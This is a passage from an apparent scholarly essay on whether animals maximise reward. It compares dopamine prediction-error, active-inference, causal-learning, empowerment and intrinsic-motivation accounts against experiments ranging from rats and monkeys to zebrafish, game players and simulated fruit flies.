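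Experiments that stimulate dopamine cells provide evidence that their activity causes learning. If a tone already predicts sugar, an animal normally learns little about a light that accompanies the tone, because the sugar produces no prediction error. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine cells as the sugar arrived in such a procedure, and the rats then learned about the added cue, apparently because the stimulation acted as an artificial prediction error. Dudman reports in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* that stimulation at the time of reward can be enough to produce and maintain reward-seeking, but that replacing a cue with stimulation is not enough. This finding is a problem for the idea that a burst of dopamine is itself the incentive that draws an animal to a reward, but not for the idea that dopamine plays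 a role in learning.

These experiments show that dopamine can drive learning, but an error signal can do that without being about reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) first let rats learn that one neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as later errors in predicting reward. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented rewards before cues instead of after them. Such a cue comes to signal both something about the reward's identity and that the reward is over. Inhibiting dopamine cells when the cue followed the reward abolished both kinds of learning, and control tests showed that the cue had not simply become unpleasant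 or easy to ignore. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal, not a value signal. A defender of reward can still say that the brain predicts reward among other things, but then a prediction error alone does not show that the animal computes a sum of rewards.

### Dopamine as confidence

Friston and colleagues interpret dopamine as the precision γ of an active-inference agent's plans, which is the agent's confidence that its plans will lead to preferred outcomes. This γ is not a discount factor. In the earlier two-armed maze, once the cue has shown which arm is good, the expected free energy is 0.87 for the good arm and 1.94 for the other. An agent with γ = 1 chooses the good arm 75% of the time, and one with γ = 4 chooses it 99% of the time. The agent also infers γ from its observations, so a cue that makes a good outcome more certain raises γ, while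 food that arrives as expected changes it little. This could explain, without any reward prediction error, why dopamine cells fire at a cue for juice but not when the juice arrives.

Philipp Schwartenbeck, Friston and colleagues tested this proposal in 2015 by scanning people's brains while they played a game. The players decided how long to wait for a high offer before accepting a low one, and could lose everything if they waited too long. Activity in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine cells followed the precision that the active-inference model estimated on each trial. However, brain scans of this kind measure blood flow, not dopamine. People also tend to be more confident of getting what they want when they expect more reward, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Even if the proposal is right, the agent's confidence depends on its prior preferences, which can play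 the same role as rewards.

### Dopamine as a record of causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) challenge reward prediction error more directly in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that animals look backwards from a reward to find what usually came before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes the animal should learn.

Suppose a bell rings before each of ten meals. The forward probability, that of a meal given the bell, is 1, and so is the backward probability, that of the bell given a meal. If the bell then rings a hundred times without food, the forward probability drops to 10/110, or 9%, but the backward probability is still 1. If instead ten more meals come without a bell, the forward probability stays at 1 and the backward probability drops to ½. An animal can use Bayes' rule to turn the backward probability into a prediction if it knows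 how often bells and meals occur.

Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in the mouse nucleus accumbens, the region with the strongest evidence for reward prediction error. They ran eleven tests in which the two theories made different predictions. In one, mice new to laboratory experiments got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine encodes a prediction error, the first drops should produce the largest response, because they are the least expected. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse. It was also larger after a long wait, whereas a prediction error should be larger when the reward comes early. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn that sugar was good.

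In other tests, mice stopped licking in anticipation when sugar no longer followed a cue, but the cue continued to trigger dopamine for a long time. The dopamine response to the cue fell faster when sugar still followed it but extra sugar also came without it. In another test, mice received two cues in sequence before the reward, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine cells from the second cue until the reward. The standard model predicts that the mice would not learn and that the first cue would produce a strong negative response, but all the mice learned and the first cue produced a positive response.

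These results count strongly against the usual versions of the reward-prediction-error model, but the model's predictions depend on how the modeller divides time into states. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every division and that they measured only one brain region. Their own model also assumes that the animal already knows the right timescale.

Later experiments have continued the dispute. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened a cue's association with reward more when they came without a cue than when a different cue preceded them. They took this as evidence for forward prediction, since both kinds of extra reward reduce the share of rewards that the original cue precedes. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that animals may treat cues for the same reward as alike, in which case the other cue would protect the association.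 This is plausible, but it adds an assumption that needs its own test. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* supports the backward account more directly. Mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, so they needed the same total time to learn across a twenty-fold difference in the number of rewards. This follows from the backward account, whereas the standard model would need a separate rule for it.

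If Jeong and colleagues are right, the best-known evidence for a reward prediction error in the brain has a different explanation. But their model also requires some stimuli to matter innately to the animal, and it scales the dopamine response to sugar by the sugar's incentive value. It gives a different account of how animals learn about rewards, but does not explain why sugar is a reward.

### Dopamine as a record of actions

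In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that does not depend on reward. They trained mice to go left or right for water depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It barely responded to reward, and did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

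They interpret this signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action. If a mouse predicts with probability 0.5 that it will go left at a low tone, and then does so, the error is 0.5. If it corrects its prediction by a fifth of the error, the probability rises to 0.6, and the next left turn at that tone produces an error of 0.4. Whatever the mouse does at a given tone becomes more likely, even if the action earns no reward.

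The recordings fit this interpretation. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in how they moved did not account for this. It grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar tone with white noise, so the mice made a familiar movement in response to an unfamiliar sound. Stimulating dopamine release in the tail during choices in one direction gradually biased the mice towards that direction, but stimulating it after the choice did not. The mice also did not prefer places where they received the stimulation, so they probably did not find it rewarding.

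A mouse that learned only from this signal could not master the task, because it starts by going left and right at random and the signal would reinforce both. In a simulation by Greenstreet and colleagues, an agent with only action prediction errors never learned, while one with both kinds of error learned faster than one with only reward prediction errors. Destroying the dopamine cells that supply the tail of the striatum also slowed learning in real mice and lowered their best performance. Mice seem to find the right response through reward first, then store it through repetition. This resembles the foraging animal that followed a list of actions after Q-learning, except that the mouse's brain may build the list while it is still learning from reward.

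Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region also responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in their own mice. Separate groups of cells may carry the two signals, but this has not been established. Greenstreet and colleagues also suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum might signal action prediction errors, but the evidence so far is indirect.

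### Habits without values

The idea that repetition alone can build a habit predates these recordings. Reinforcement-learning models had usually treated a habit as a stored value, so that a rat presses a lever because pressing has earned a high average return. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) instead modelled habits as the direct strengthening of recently taken actions.

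In both models, a well-trained rat can keep pressing a lever after the food has become worthless to it. The models differ in whether habits store average returns or repetition. Suppose a person chooses one button 80 times and another 20 times, and both pay the same on average. The two habits should be equally strong if they store average returns, but the first should be stronger if they store repetition. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response independently of its value. More frequent choices produced stronger habits, and these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit.

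*Hierarchical Action Control* raises an objection based on experiments in which rats learned two sequences of actions, each leading to a different outcome. When one outcome lost its value, the rats performed the sequence leading to it less often, but the individual actions did not become less frequent. A test that counted only single actions would have classified the behaviour as habitual, even though the rats were still choosing whole sequences for their outcomes. A behaviour that appears insensitive to value is therefore not necessarily value-free. The objection does not rule out an effect of repetition, and the result of Nebe and colleagues does not depend on that kind of test.

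### Whether the brain computes economic value

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, go further and doubt that the brain normally computes values even for deliberate choices. By value they mean the worth of a single item on a common scale, like a price that applies to apples, cars and free time. They accept that a brain can compute such values when it has to. But someone choosing between an orange and a car rarely needs to, because one meets the present need and the other doesn't. People can also compare flats by rent first, and by size only if the rents are similar.

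Many cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, fire more for options an animal prefers. Hayden and Niv argue that these cells may respond to attention, the identity of the option or the coming choice, all of which vary with preference. In one early experiment, cells responded weakly to an option paired with a better one and strongly to the same option paired with a worse one. Such responses reflect the result of a comparison, so they cannot supply the values being compared. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If cells encode value on a common scale, their response to two novel offers of 0.1 ml of juice made together should match their response to a single offer of 0.2 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tried this.

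Their alternative is that the brain learns policies directly. In an actor-critic algorithm, a critic learns the value of each situation and computes prediction errors, and an actor uses these errors to make actions more or less likely. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up giving them strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then chooses perfectly, but nobody could work out the amounts of juice from those strengths, or even tell that the last two actions were equally good.

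Hayden and Niv cite an experiment in which people learned to choose the better of two winning options and the better of two losing ones. For example, the winning options might pay 1 point on 75% and 25% of trials, and the losing options might take away 1 point on 25% and 75%. When people later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the losing one, even though in this example it loses 0.25 points on average and the winning one gains 0.25. This makes sense if they had learned policies, because they had learned to choose the better losing option and avoid the worse winning one.

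A defender of value can explain the mistake by supposing that people judge each outcome relative to the average for its context. The worse winner then scores 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25, and the better loser scores −0.25 + 0.50 = +0.25. Hayden and Niv concede that values rescaled to their context can explain some similar effects. They also mention experiments in which cells' responses to an option were more stable across contexts. Chandra Sripada has defended the general view that minds contain simple representations of expected value that steer behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2026) accepts this view in *Evidentialism about Reward*, based on several lines of evidence.

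Even if Hayden and Niv are right about choice, their main example of policy learning requires a reward signal. The critic cannot compute a prediction error without a signal of how good the juice was, and if it learns from both juice and warmth, it needs a number for each. Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement learning presupposes a common scale in this sense, but add that the numbers need not be consistent enough to count as economic values. Their argument is therefore stronger against economic values in the brain than against reward.

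### Innate rewards and acquired goals

If animals have a reward signal, something has to determine which events produce it. One answer is that evolution fixed a short list, including food, sex and bodily harm, and that everything else gains value by predicting these. This suits learning algorithms, which need a simple and stable signal. De Font-Reaulx objects that this view makes love and science mere means to such rewards. The view also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal, yet people often regard compulsive reward-seeking as a problem and try to resist it.

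Turner's distinction between being trained by reward and pursuing it weakens the objection about the button. It shows that an innate reward signal could shape what people want without making them want the signal itself. A scientist, for example, might love science for its own sake because reward had once reinforced her curiosity.

Another answer is that reward depends on an agent's current goals. In 2019, Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed that animals compare their current state with a desired one and try to reduce the difference along several dimensions. This extends the set-point idea beyond the body. For a student who has done six exercises and wants to finish ten, each further exercise is rewarding because it brings the total closer to ten, while the same exercise brings no reward to someone without that goal.

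De Font-Reaulx mainly objects that goal-based reward leads to a regress. People acquire goals such as proving a theorem, presumably by learning. But if learning requires a reward, and reward consists in reaching goals, some earlier goal must have guided the learning. The regress can end in innate goals, such as staying warm and fed, but then the theory needs innate rewards. The theory would still differ from the first answer if acquired goals also produced rewards.

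His solution is to distinguish the signal an agent learns from and the quantity it tries to maximise. He treats an innate reward signal as evidence about that quantity, which is hidden and which he calls basic value, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. Someone who knows that a drug produced the signal can discount it, as people discount an optical illusion. Reasoning can also change an estimate of basic value directly, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. Under standard assumptions, ordinary temporal-difference learning still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average, but not if basic value depends on healthy eating while the signal responds to sugar.

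Taste plays a similar part in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, where it helps estimate how much a meal will reduce the drive, and the taste of saccharin is misleading. Keramati and Gutkin can check this estimate against blood glucose, whereas de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation. If theorists could infer basic value only from what people end up wanting, they could fit it to any behaviour. The doughnut example does not settle the matter either, because a defender of innate rewards can say that the label makes the reader expect to feel ill or gain weight.

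## What the accounts predict differently, and the experiments

A theorist can fit some reward to almost any behaviour, so no experiment can rule out that an animal is maximising one. Experimenters can only test specific rewards chosen in advance. The simplest is a plain reward, meaning food, water, money or safety with no bonus for curiosity or variety. The table compares its predictions with those of its rivals, assuming that all choices are equally safe.

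| Account | Variability after full learning | More options, same payoff | Paying for useless information | Learning without any reward | Response to changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | None, except between equally good actions | Indifferent | No | Can learn a map, but has no reason to explore | Finds a new route to the same reward |
| Reward plus curiosity bonus | Fades | Prefers them only while they are new | Yes, while there is something to learn | Yes | Explores the change, then returns to reward |
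| Reward plus action-entropy bonus | Lasts | Prefers them | No | Wanders, and may learn a map on the way | Same reward, with a pull towards new options |
| Empowerment | Little | Prefers them if their results differ | Only if knowing increases control | Needs a model from elsewhere | Moves to wherever control is now greatest |
| Active inference | Little when precision is high | Prefers them if preferences are weak and outcomes varied | Yes, up to a limit | Yes | Explores the change, then pursues the same preferences |
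| Maximum occupancy | Lasts | Prefers them | No | Wanders, and may learn a map on the way | Moves to wherever more paths are open |
| Knowledge seeking | Indifferent between actions | Prefers them only if they teach it something | Yes | Yes | Explores until it knows the new rules |
| Set-point control | None needed | Indifferent | No | Has no reason to explore | Corrects the same bodily errors |

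Information is useless if it cannot change what the animal gets. A plain reward maximiser will check which side the food is on if it can then choose a side, but not if the outcome is already fixed. Seeking useful information is therefore not evidence against reward-based accounts, and experiments must offer useless information to distinguish a curious agent from a plain reward maximiser.

The bonuses make reward accounts much harder to distinguish from their rivals. A reward account with a bonus for varied action makes nearly the same predictions as maximum occupancy, and one with a curiosity bonus comes close to active inference. The noisy television distinguishes curiosity from empowerment because some curious agents never stop watching it, while an agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to watch. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) notes that agents built to maximise control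 often assume a fixed model of the world, which is why the table lists their model as coming from elsewhere.

Most of the experiments bear on whether an observer can describe an animal as maximising a given reward. Some also bear on the other senses in which an animal might need reward: it might receive reward as an input, compute with a reward function, or have been shaped by reward in the past.

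### Learning a maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. The rats that never found food improved only a little over the 17 days, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*.

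The third group must have learned much of the layout before there was any food, which psychologists call latent learning. An agent using only basic Q-learning could not do this. Suppose the maze has 14 junctions in a row and the agent first finds food on day 11. That day's experience raises the value of its choice at the last junction only. On day 12 the value spreads to the junction before it, and it reaches the first junction on day 24. Some learning methods pass credit back faster, but an agent that had learned a map could work out the whole route after a single meal.

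The experiment is strong evidence that animals can learn about the world without receiving food as a reward, but it does not show that they can do without reward altogether. The rats used what they knew only when food gave them a reason to, as one would expect of a planner that computes with a reward function. The experiment also does not show why the unfed rats moved through the maze. Curiosity, a liking for varied action or a wish to get out would each have led them to move around and learn the layout.

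### Errors that survive training

A plain reward maximiser should stop making mistakes on an easy task once it has mastered it, but mice keep making them. Zoe Ashwood and colleagues (2022) analysed the choices of 37 trained mice that turned a wheel to report whether a pattern had appeared on the left or the right, and got water for correct answers. The mice made errors even when the pattern was easy to see, and these errors came in stretches, as if the mice alternated between attending to the pattern and favouring one side, often staying in one state for tens or hundreds of trials.

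Such stretches are hard to explain with any theory that adds a little randomness to each choice. If a mouse erred independently on 10% of easy trials, the chance of it getting five given trials in a row wrong would be 1 in 100,000. Maximum occupancy and reward with an entropy bonus both predict lasting variability, but in their simplest form they predict scattered errors.

Errors may also be useful. Sashank Pisupati and colleagues (2021) found that rats made fewer errors of this kind when they could both see and hear the signal, and that changing the size of the rewards also altered the errors. They interpret the errors as exploration by rats still unsure what each action is worth. A reward maximiser that thought the rules might change would also explore, so variability in a rewarded task is weak evidence for an intrinsic motive.

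Experiments without food are more informative. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which mice sought out highly variable lights and sounds, and liked them as much or more once they knew what to expect. An animal that wanted only information should have lost interest. The finding fits a lasting taste for variety and rules out the idea that these mice maximise food alone. It does not show whether variety produces a reward signal in their brains.

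### Paying to know sooner

Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka (2009) offered two monkeys a choice between two targets. Either target led, after a few seconds, with equal probability to a large or small drink of water. One target first produced a cue that showed which drink was coming, while the other produced a cue unrelated to the drink's size. Both monkeys came to choose the informative target on most trials, although it brought them no more water. In a later experiment by Tommy Blanchard and colleagues (2015), monkeys gave up some water for such informative cues.

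People do this as well. Daniel Bennett and colleagues (2016) found that people would give up part of their possible winnings to learn the result of a lottery early, even though they could not change it. In a study by Johnny King Lau and colleagues (2020), people risked electric shocks to find out how a magic trick worked.

These choices count against plain reward maximisation, because the information could not improve the outcome. Adding the pleasure of looking forward to a reward does not by itself explain them. Suppose expecting a large drink brings 4 units of pleasure and expecting a small one brings none. The informative cue then brings 4 units half the time, an average of 2, and the meaningless cue, which leaves the odds even, also brings 2. To explain the preference, the theorist needs a further assumption, for instance that good news makes anticipation more intense than the odds alone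 would.

That addition has some support. Caroline Charpentier and colleagues (2018) found that people wanted information more when a lottery was likely to bring good news than when it was likely to bring bad news. An agent that seeks only information should be equally keen to learn the outcome of a lottery with a 90% chance of winning and one with a 10% chance, because the two are equally uncertain and either outcome provides 0.33 nats of information on average.

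In the 2009 experiment, the same dopamine cells responded to the prospect of information and of water. If these cells carry a reward signal, knowing in advance can produce it. The studies are therefore evidence against the view that monkeys and people maximise water or money, but they are compatible with an internal reward that includes information.

### The pull of having a choice

In 1980, Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden let pigeons choose between a situation with several keys that could bring food and one with a single key. The pigeons tended to prefer several keys, even though the food was the same in both. Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado (2011) found a similar preference in people. Participants favoured a cue that let them choose between two options over a cue that left the choice to a computer, although choosing did not raise their average winnings.

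Maximum occupancy predicts this directly. Three usable keys allow an action entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and a single key allows none. Empowerment's prediction depends on what the pigeon observes. If it observes only the food, every key has the same result and empowerment is zero in both situations. If it also observes which key it pecked, empowerment with three keys is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that their agent avoids a room with more actions if it also contains many absorbing states, so a fair test has to keep the danger equal.

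A defender of reward can explain the preference for choice by the animal's history. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single option is worth 0.50 on average, and the better of two is worth 0.67. An animal that has usually gained by choosing could come to value choice itself, or evolution could have given it that value. These experiments therefore show that subjects are not maximising only the experiment's payoffs, but they cannot rule out that past reward shaped the preference. Raising animals where choosing never helped would test that explanation.

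### Making humans and aliens in an alchemy game

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied a much richer set of choices. In the online game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. A successful combination permanently adds a new element to their inventory. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The data covered 29,493 unpaid players, who made about 4.7 million attempts in total and found an average of 51 elements each.

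Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help make. Combining life with clay produces a human, which leads to 83 others, while combining life with space produces an alien, which leads to one. This measure is simpler than the information-theoretic one but keeps the idea of having more to do next. Since players don't know the game's rules in advance, a neural network trained on word meanings and part of the game estimated what they might expect from each combination.

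The players' choices followed these estimates. In a statistical model that compared each chosen combination with a random alternative, empowerment had a weight of 0.38, and a preference for rarely used elements had a weight of 0.22. Players were also more likely to continue after making empowering elements. The tendency to reuse recent elements had the largest weight, 1.76, partly because the game leaves them on the screen after a failed attempt. Empowerment kept its weight when the model included this tendency.

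Players might have chosen combinations because they were likely to work. To check this, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with alternatives that would also have succeeded, and failed choices only with alternatives that would also have failed. Empowerment still predicted the choices, but its weight was only 0.08. They also ran two smaller versions of the game with the same underlying rules. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 among the 97 people who saw ordinary names and pictures, and −0.05 among the 98 who saw meaningless names and scrambled pictures. People can pursue empowering elements only if they have some idea of what those elements will do.

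But a player who enjoys discovery would behave in much the same way. Suppose each new element brings an internal reward of 1. Making an alien or a human brings 1 now, but the alien can bring at most 1 more later and the human up to 83, so a far-sighted player should make the human. Matching choices by immediate success does not rule out this explanation, because the choices still differ in the later discoveries they allow. People in the smaller games received money for new elements, which gave them a practical reason to prefer empowering ones, and they behaved like the unpaid players. Telling players that their next combination will be their last could separate the two motives, because of the two, only empowerment would still give them a reason to prefer the human.

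The study thus supports the view that players value what an element makes possible, and seriously challenges the view that they value only immediate success. It does not show whether they compute empowerment or the value of future discoveries.

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, a simple game of gathering materials and making tools. The researchers recruited 24 adults and analysed data from 26 children aged 8 to 12, who could play for up to 20 minutes without a score or a stated aim. Players who got further tended to visit more varied states and have more empowerment. The link with empowerment is hard to interpret because the measure adds up control over all the states a player has experienced. A player who makes progress for any reason experiences more states and so tends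 to score higher on it.

The agents in the same study show that inferring a motive from behaviour is risky. Lidayan and colleagues trained one kind of agent to seek varied states, another to seek novelty and a third on an extrinsic reward for reaching milestones. The variety seekers ended up with less varied states than the agents given the extrinsic reward. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this may be because they measured variety over a few features that a player can control, whereas the agents had to estimate it from a much more detailed description of the game, which included meaningless variation. The experiment bears on which reward best describes people, and adults explored further than either kind of intrinsically motivated agent. However, no agent sought empowerment, so the experiment could not test whether that motive would have produced human-like play.

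### Active inference and neurons in a dish

Direct comparisons of active inference with reward have the same difficulty as the alchemy game. Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2015) used a series of simple choices to test whether people valued keeping more outcomes open as well as higher payoffs. A model based on minimising surprise predicted the choices better than one based on payoffs alone, and people also favoured varied outcomes in a version without payoffs. This is evidence that plain reward maximisation does not describe their behaviour. But reward plus a bonus for the entropy of outcomes would produce the same preference, so the comparison does not show that prior preferences explain the choices better than rewards do.

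Brett Kagan and colleagues (2022) grew human and mouse brain cells on an array of electrodes and connected the culture to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical stimulation indicated where the ball was, and activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle. The culture received a brief, regular stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of irregular stimulation when it missed. If neurons act to make their input predictable, they should learn to hit the ball.

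Within five minutes the cultures were keeping the ball in play longer, and cultures that received no such feedback did not improve in the same way. Kagan and colleagues presented this as support for the free-energy principle and said the cultures showed sentience. Fuat Balci and colleagues (2023) replied that talk of intelligence and sentience went far beyond the evidence.

The inference from learning to free energy has another problem. The stimulus after a miss was less predictable than the one after a hit, but it was also stronger and much longer. Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom reported in 2001 that cultured neurons can learn a response that makes stimulation stop, so the cultures here may also have changed until the stimulation ended. A cleaner test would use stimuli that differ only in predictability.

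The experiment bears on whether a learner needs to receive reward as an input. The culture had no dopamine system to mark hits as good, which suggests that this kind of learning doesn't require a specialised reward signal. But the experimenters chose what stimulus the culture received after a hit and after a miss. That feedback functioned as an extrinsic reward, even if predictability is what made it effective.

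### Zebrafish that give up and try again

Changing how an animal's actions affect its surroundings can reveal more than watching it in a familiar world. Larval zebrafish swim against a current to hold their position, which they judge by sight. In a 2019 experiment, Yu Mu and colleagues held fish in place and showed them a pattern that made them seem to drift backwards however hard they swam. The fish struggled, went passive, and later tried again. Certain neurons signalled that swimming had failed, and glia, the non-neuronal cells around them, accumulated this signal until it suppressed swimming.

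Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, tried to reproduce this behaviour with an intrinsic reward. Their virtual fish first learned a model of ordinary water, which the experimenters then froze. In the new setting, the fish learned a second model, and the mismatch ε between the two models' predictions was large when it swam and small when it rested. The reward was

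r = |ε̄ − ε|

where ε̄ is a running average of the mismatch. Suppose ε is 1 for swimming and 0 for resting, and the average has risen to 0.65 after a bout of swimming. Swimming now brings a reward of 0.35 and resting brings 0.65, so the fish should rest. Once the average has fallen below one half, swimming brings more again.

Agents with this reward alternated steadily between activity and rest, while agents with four established rewards for curiosity eventually became either active or passive all the time. Keller and colleagues also matched individual units in the agents' networks to cells recorded in real fish. The new reward gave the best match, accounting for nearly all the activity that was consistent across fish.

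The match with brain activity is impressive, but the behaviour is less surprising. The absolute value in the formula rewards any departure from the recent average, and Keller and colleagues chose it to encourage switching. A reward designed after seeing fish switch is bound to do better on this test than rewards designed for other purposes. The result would be more persuasive if the same formula predicted what fish do in a setting that wasn't used to design it.

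The agents were also not free of extrinsic reward. All of them received a fixed penalty for effort, and the model of ordinary water came from a fish trained with a reward for regaining its position and then resting. The controls included an agent that only saved energy, and so had no reason to swim, and one that only sought varied actions. Neither shows what a fish would do if it were rewarded for holding its position and penalized for effort.

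Such a fish might well give up and try again. Suppose a bout of swimming loses it 1 unit of reward, regaining control of its position gains it 50, and there is a 5% chance that control has returned since the last attempt. Trying then gains 2.5 units on average, more than the 1 it loses. After a failure the chance drops to almost nothing, and the fish should rest until the chance has risen again. A plain reward maximiser also searches for useful information in this way. The study therefore shows that an intrinsic reward can describe the fish's behaviour, but it doesn't rule out an extrinsic one.

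### Twenty motives in a virtual fly

The fruit-fly study by Kutscher and colleagues, published in October 2026, makes a much broader comparison and leaves less room for a reward designed to fit. They used the same virtual fly to test 20 existing intrinsic objectives, which they sort into rewards for curiosity, varied experience and competence. The fly had a realistic body and could see, smell and sense its own posture. Ten times a second, it chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. They did one training run per objective, each lasting 50 million choices, in arenas with obstacles and smells.

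The experimenters then stopped all learning and put each virtual fly on a ball in the dark, with no smells. This copied an experiment by Luke Brezovec and colleagues (2023), in which nine real flies each walked on a ball for 30 minutes. Activity in one part of their brains predicted the direction of a turn about 8 to 15 seconds in advance.

Nine of the 20 objectives produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. The best overall match was DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning distinguishable skills. The table shows how accurately a statistical model predicted the direction of a turn in advance, where 50% is chance. Turning bias is the logarithm of the ratio of right to left turns.

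| | Real flies | DIAYN | Untrained DIAYN network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from brain or network activity | 66.5% | 82.1% | 53.9% |
| Prediction from earlier movement | 60.5% | 74.7% | 52.3% |
| Turning bias, average | 0.17 | −0.37 | −0.05 |
| Turning bias, standard deviation | 1.90 | 2.27 | 0.34 |

In both real flies and DIAYN, internal activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as well as earlier movement did. DIAYN also reproduced the wide differences between individual flies, some of which almost always turned to one side. The difference between two components of the activity correlated with turning speed (0.15 in DIAYN, 0.19 in flies), and their sum correlated with forward speed (0.41 in DIAYN, 0.43 in flies).

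The virtual fly probably does not plan its turns many seconds ahead. Its training episodes lasted only five seconds, so training could not have rewarded it for preparing a turn eight seconds in advance. A simpler explanation is that each DIAYN fly kept one skill for the whole 30 minutes, and the network received that skill's label at every step. If half the skills turned left 90% of the time and the other half turned right 90% of the time, knowing the label would predict turns with 90% accuracy. The fly's posture alone predicted turns with 79.1% accuracy, almost as well as its network's activity did. Kutscher and colleagues also suggest that the activity reflects a lasting strategy rather than individual movements.

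Another skill-learning method, CSF, held each skill for just as long as DIAYN did, but its network predicted turns with only 52.7% accuracy. Holding a skill for a long time was therefore not enough by itself, and DIAYN's objective must have helped to make its skills differ in how they turn.

The same caution applies to the real flies. One fly made 543 right turns and 27 left turns, and another made 140 left turns and 2 right turns. Based on the published counts, someone who knew only which fly was turning could predict the direction with 63% balanced accuracy, compared with 66.5% from brain activity. The analysis pooled turns from all nine flies and tested its predictions on other turns by the same flies, so some of the accuracy from brain activity could come from recognising the fly, if the recordings allow that. Some of the differences between flies may not be behavioural, since Brezovec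 and colleagues attributed part of the bias to small asymmetries in how they mounted each fly on the ball.

Kutscher and colleagues ran an extrinsic-reward baseline. They trained a fly to approach a smell, using 10 million choices instead of 50 million, by which time its success rate had stopped rising. On the ball it turned only to the right, so they could not score its predictions. This is a weak test of extrinsic reward, because the fly had learned to follow a smell and the ball setup had none. It had also learned a single task, whereas DIAYN had 50 skills. A fairer baseline would receive the same labels as DIAYN, with a different fixed reward for each. If it matched the flies as well as DIAYN did, the variety of skills, rather than the intrinsic way of choosing them, would explain the result.

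The study also covers only some of the rival accounts. Agents trained on four versions of empowerment did badly, but these versions covered only one short step ahead. One of the agents turned right about 500 times a minute, and another never turned at all. No agent minimised expected free energy or maximised the entropy of its future actions. Each objective had only one training run, so a poor result may reflect an unlucky run or a difficult optimisation instead of a bad theory.

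All 20 agents learned by reinforcement learning on an intrinsic reward, so the study gives no support to the idea that a fly could learn without a reward signal. It supports the narrower claim that an intrinsic reward can produce fly-like behaviour without any reward for food or safety. During the test on the ball, the agents received no reward and followed what they had already learned. The study therefore bears most directly on whether an agent needs to have been shaped by a reward in the past.

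For real flies, that shaping may have happened during evolution. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly has one fairly fixed strategy and that the population benefits from having many. DIAYN's reward for a skill depends on how it differs from all the others. The virtual fly could compute this reward because a single network practised all 50 skills, but a real fly with only one strategy has no others to compare it with. If the suggestion is right, natural selection could have favoured the variety that DIAYN describes without any individual fly receiving DIAYN's reward.
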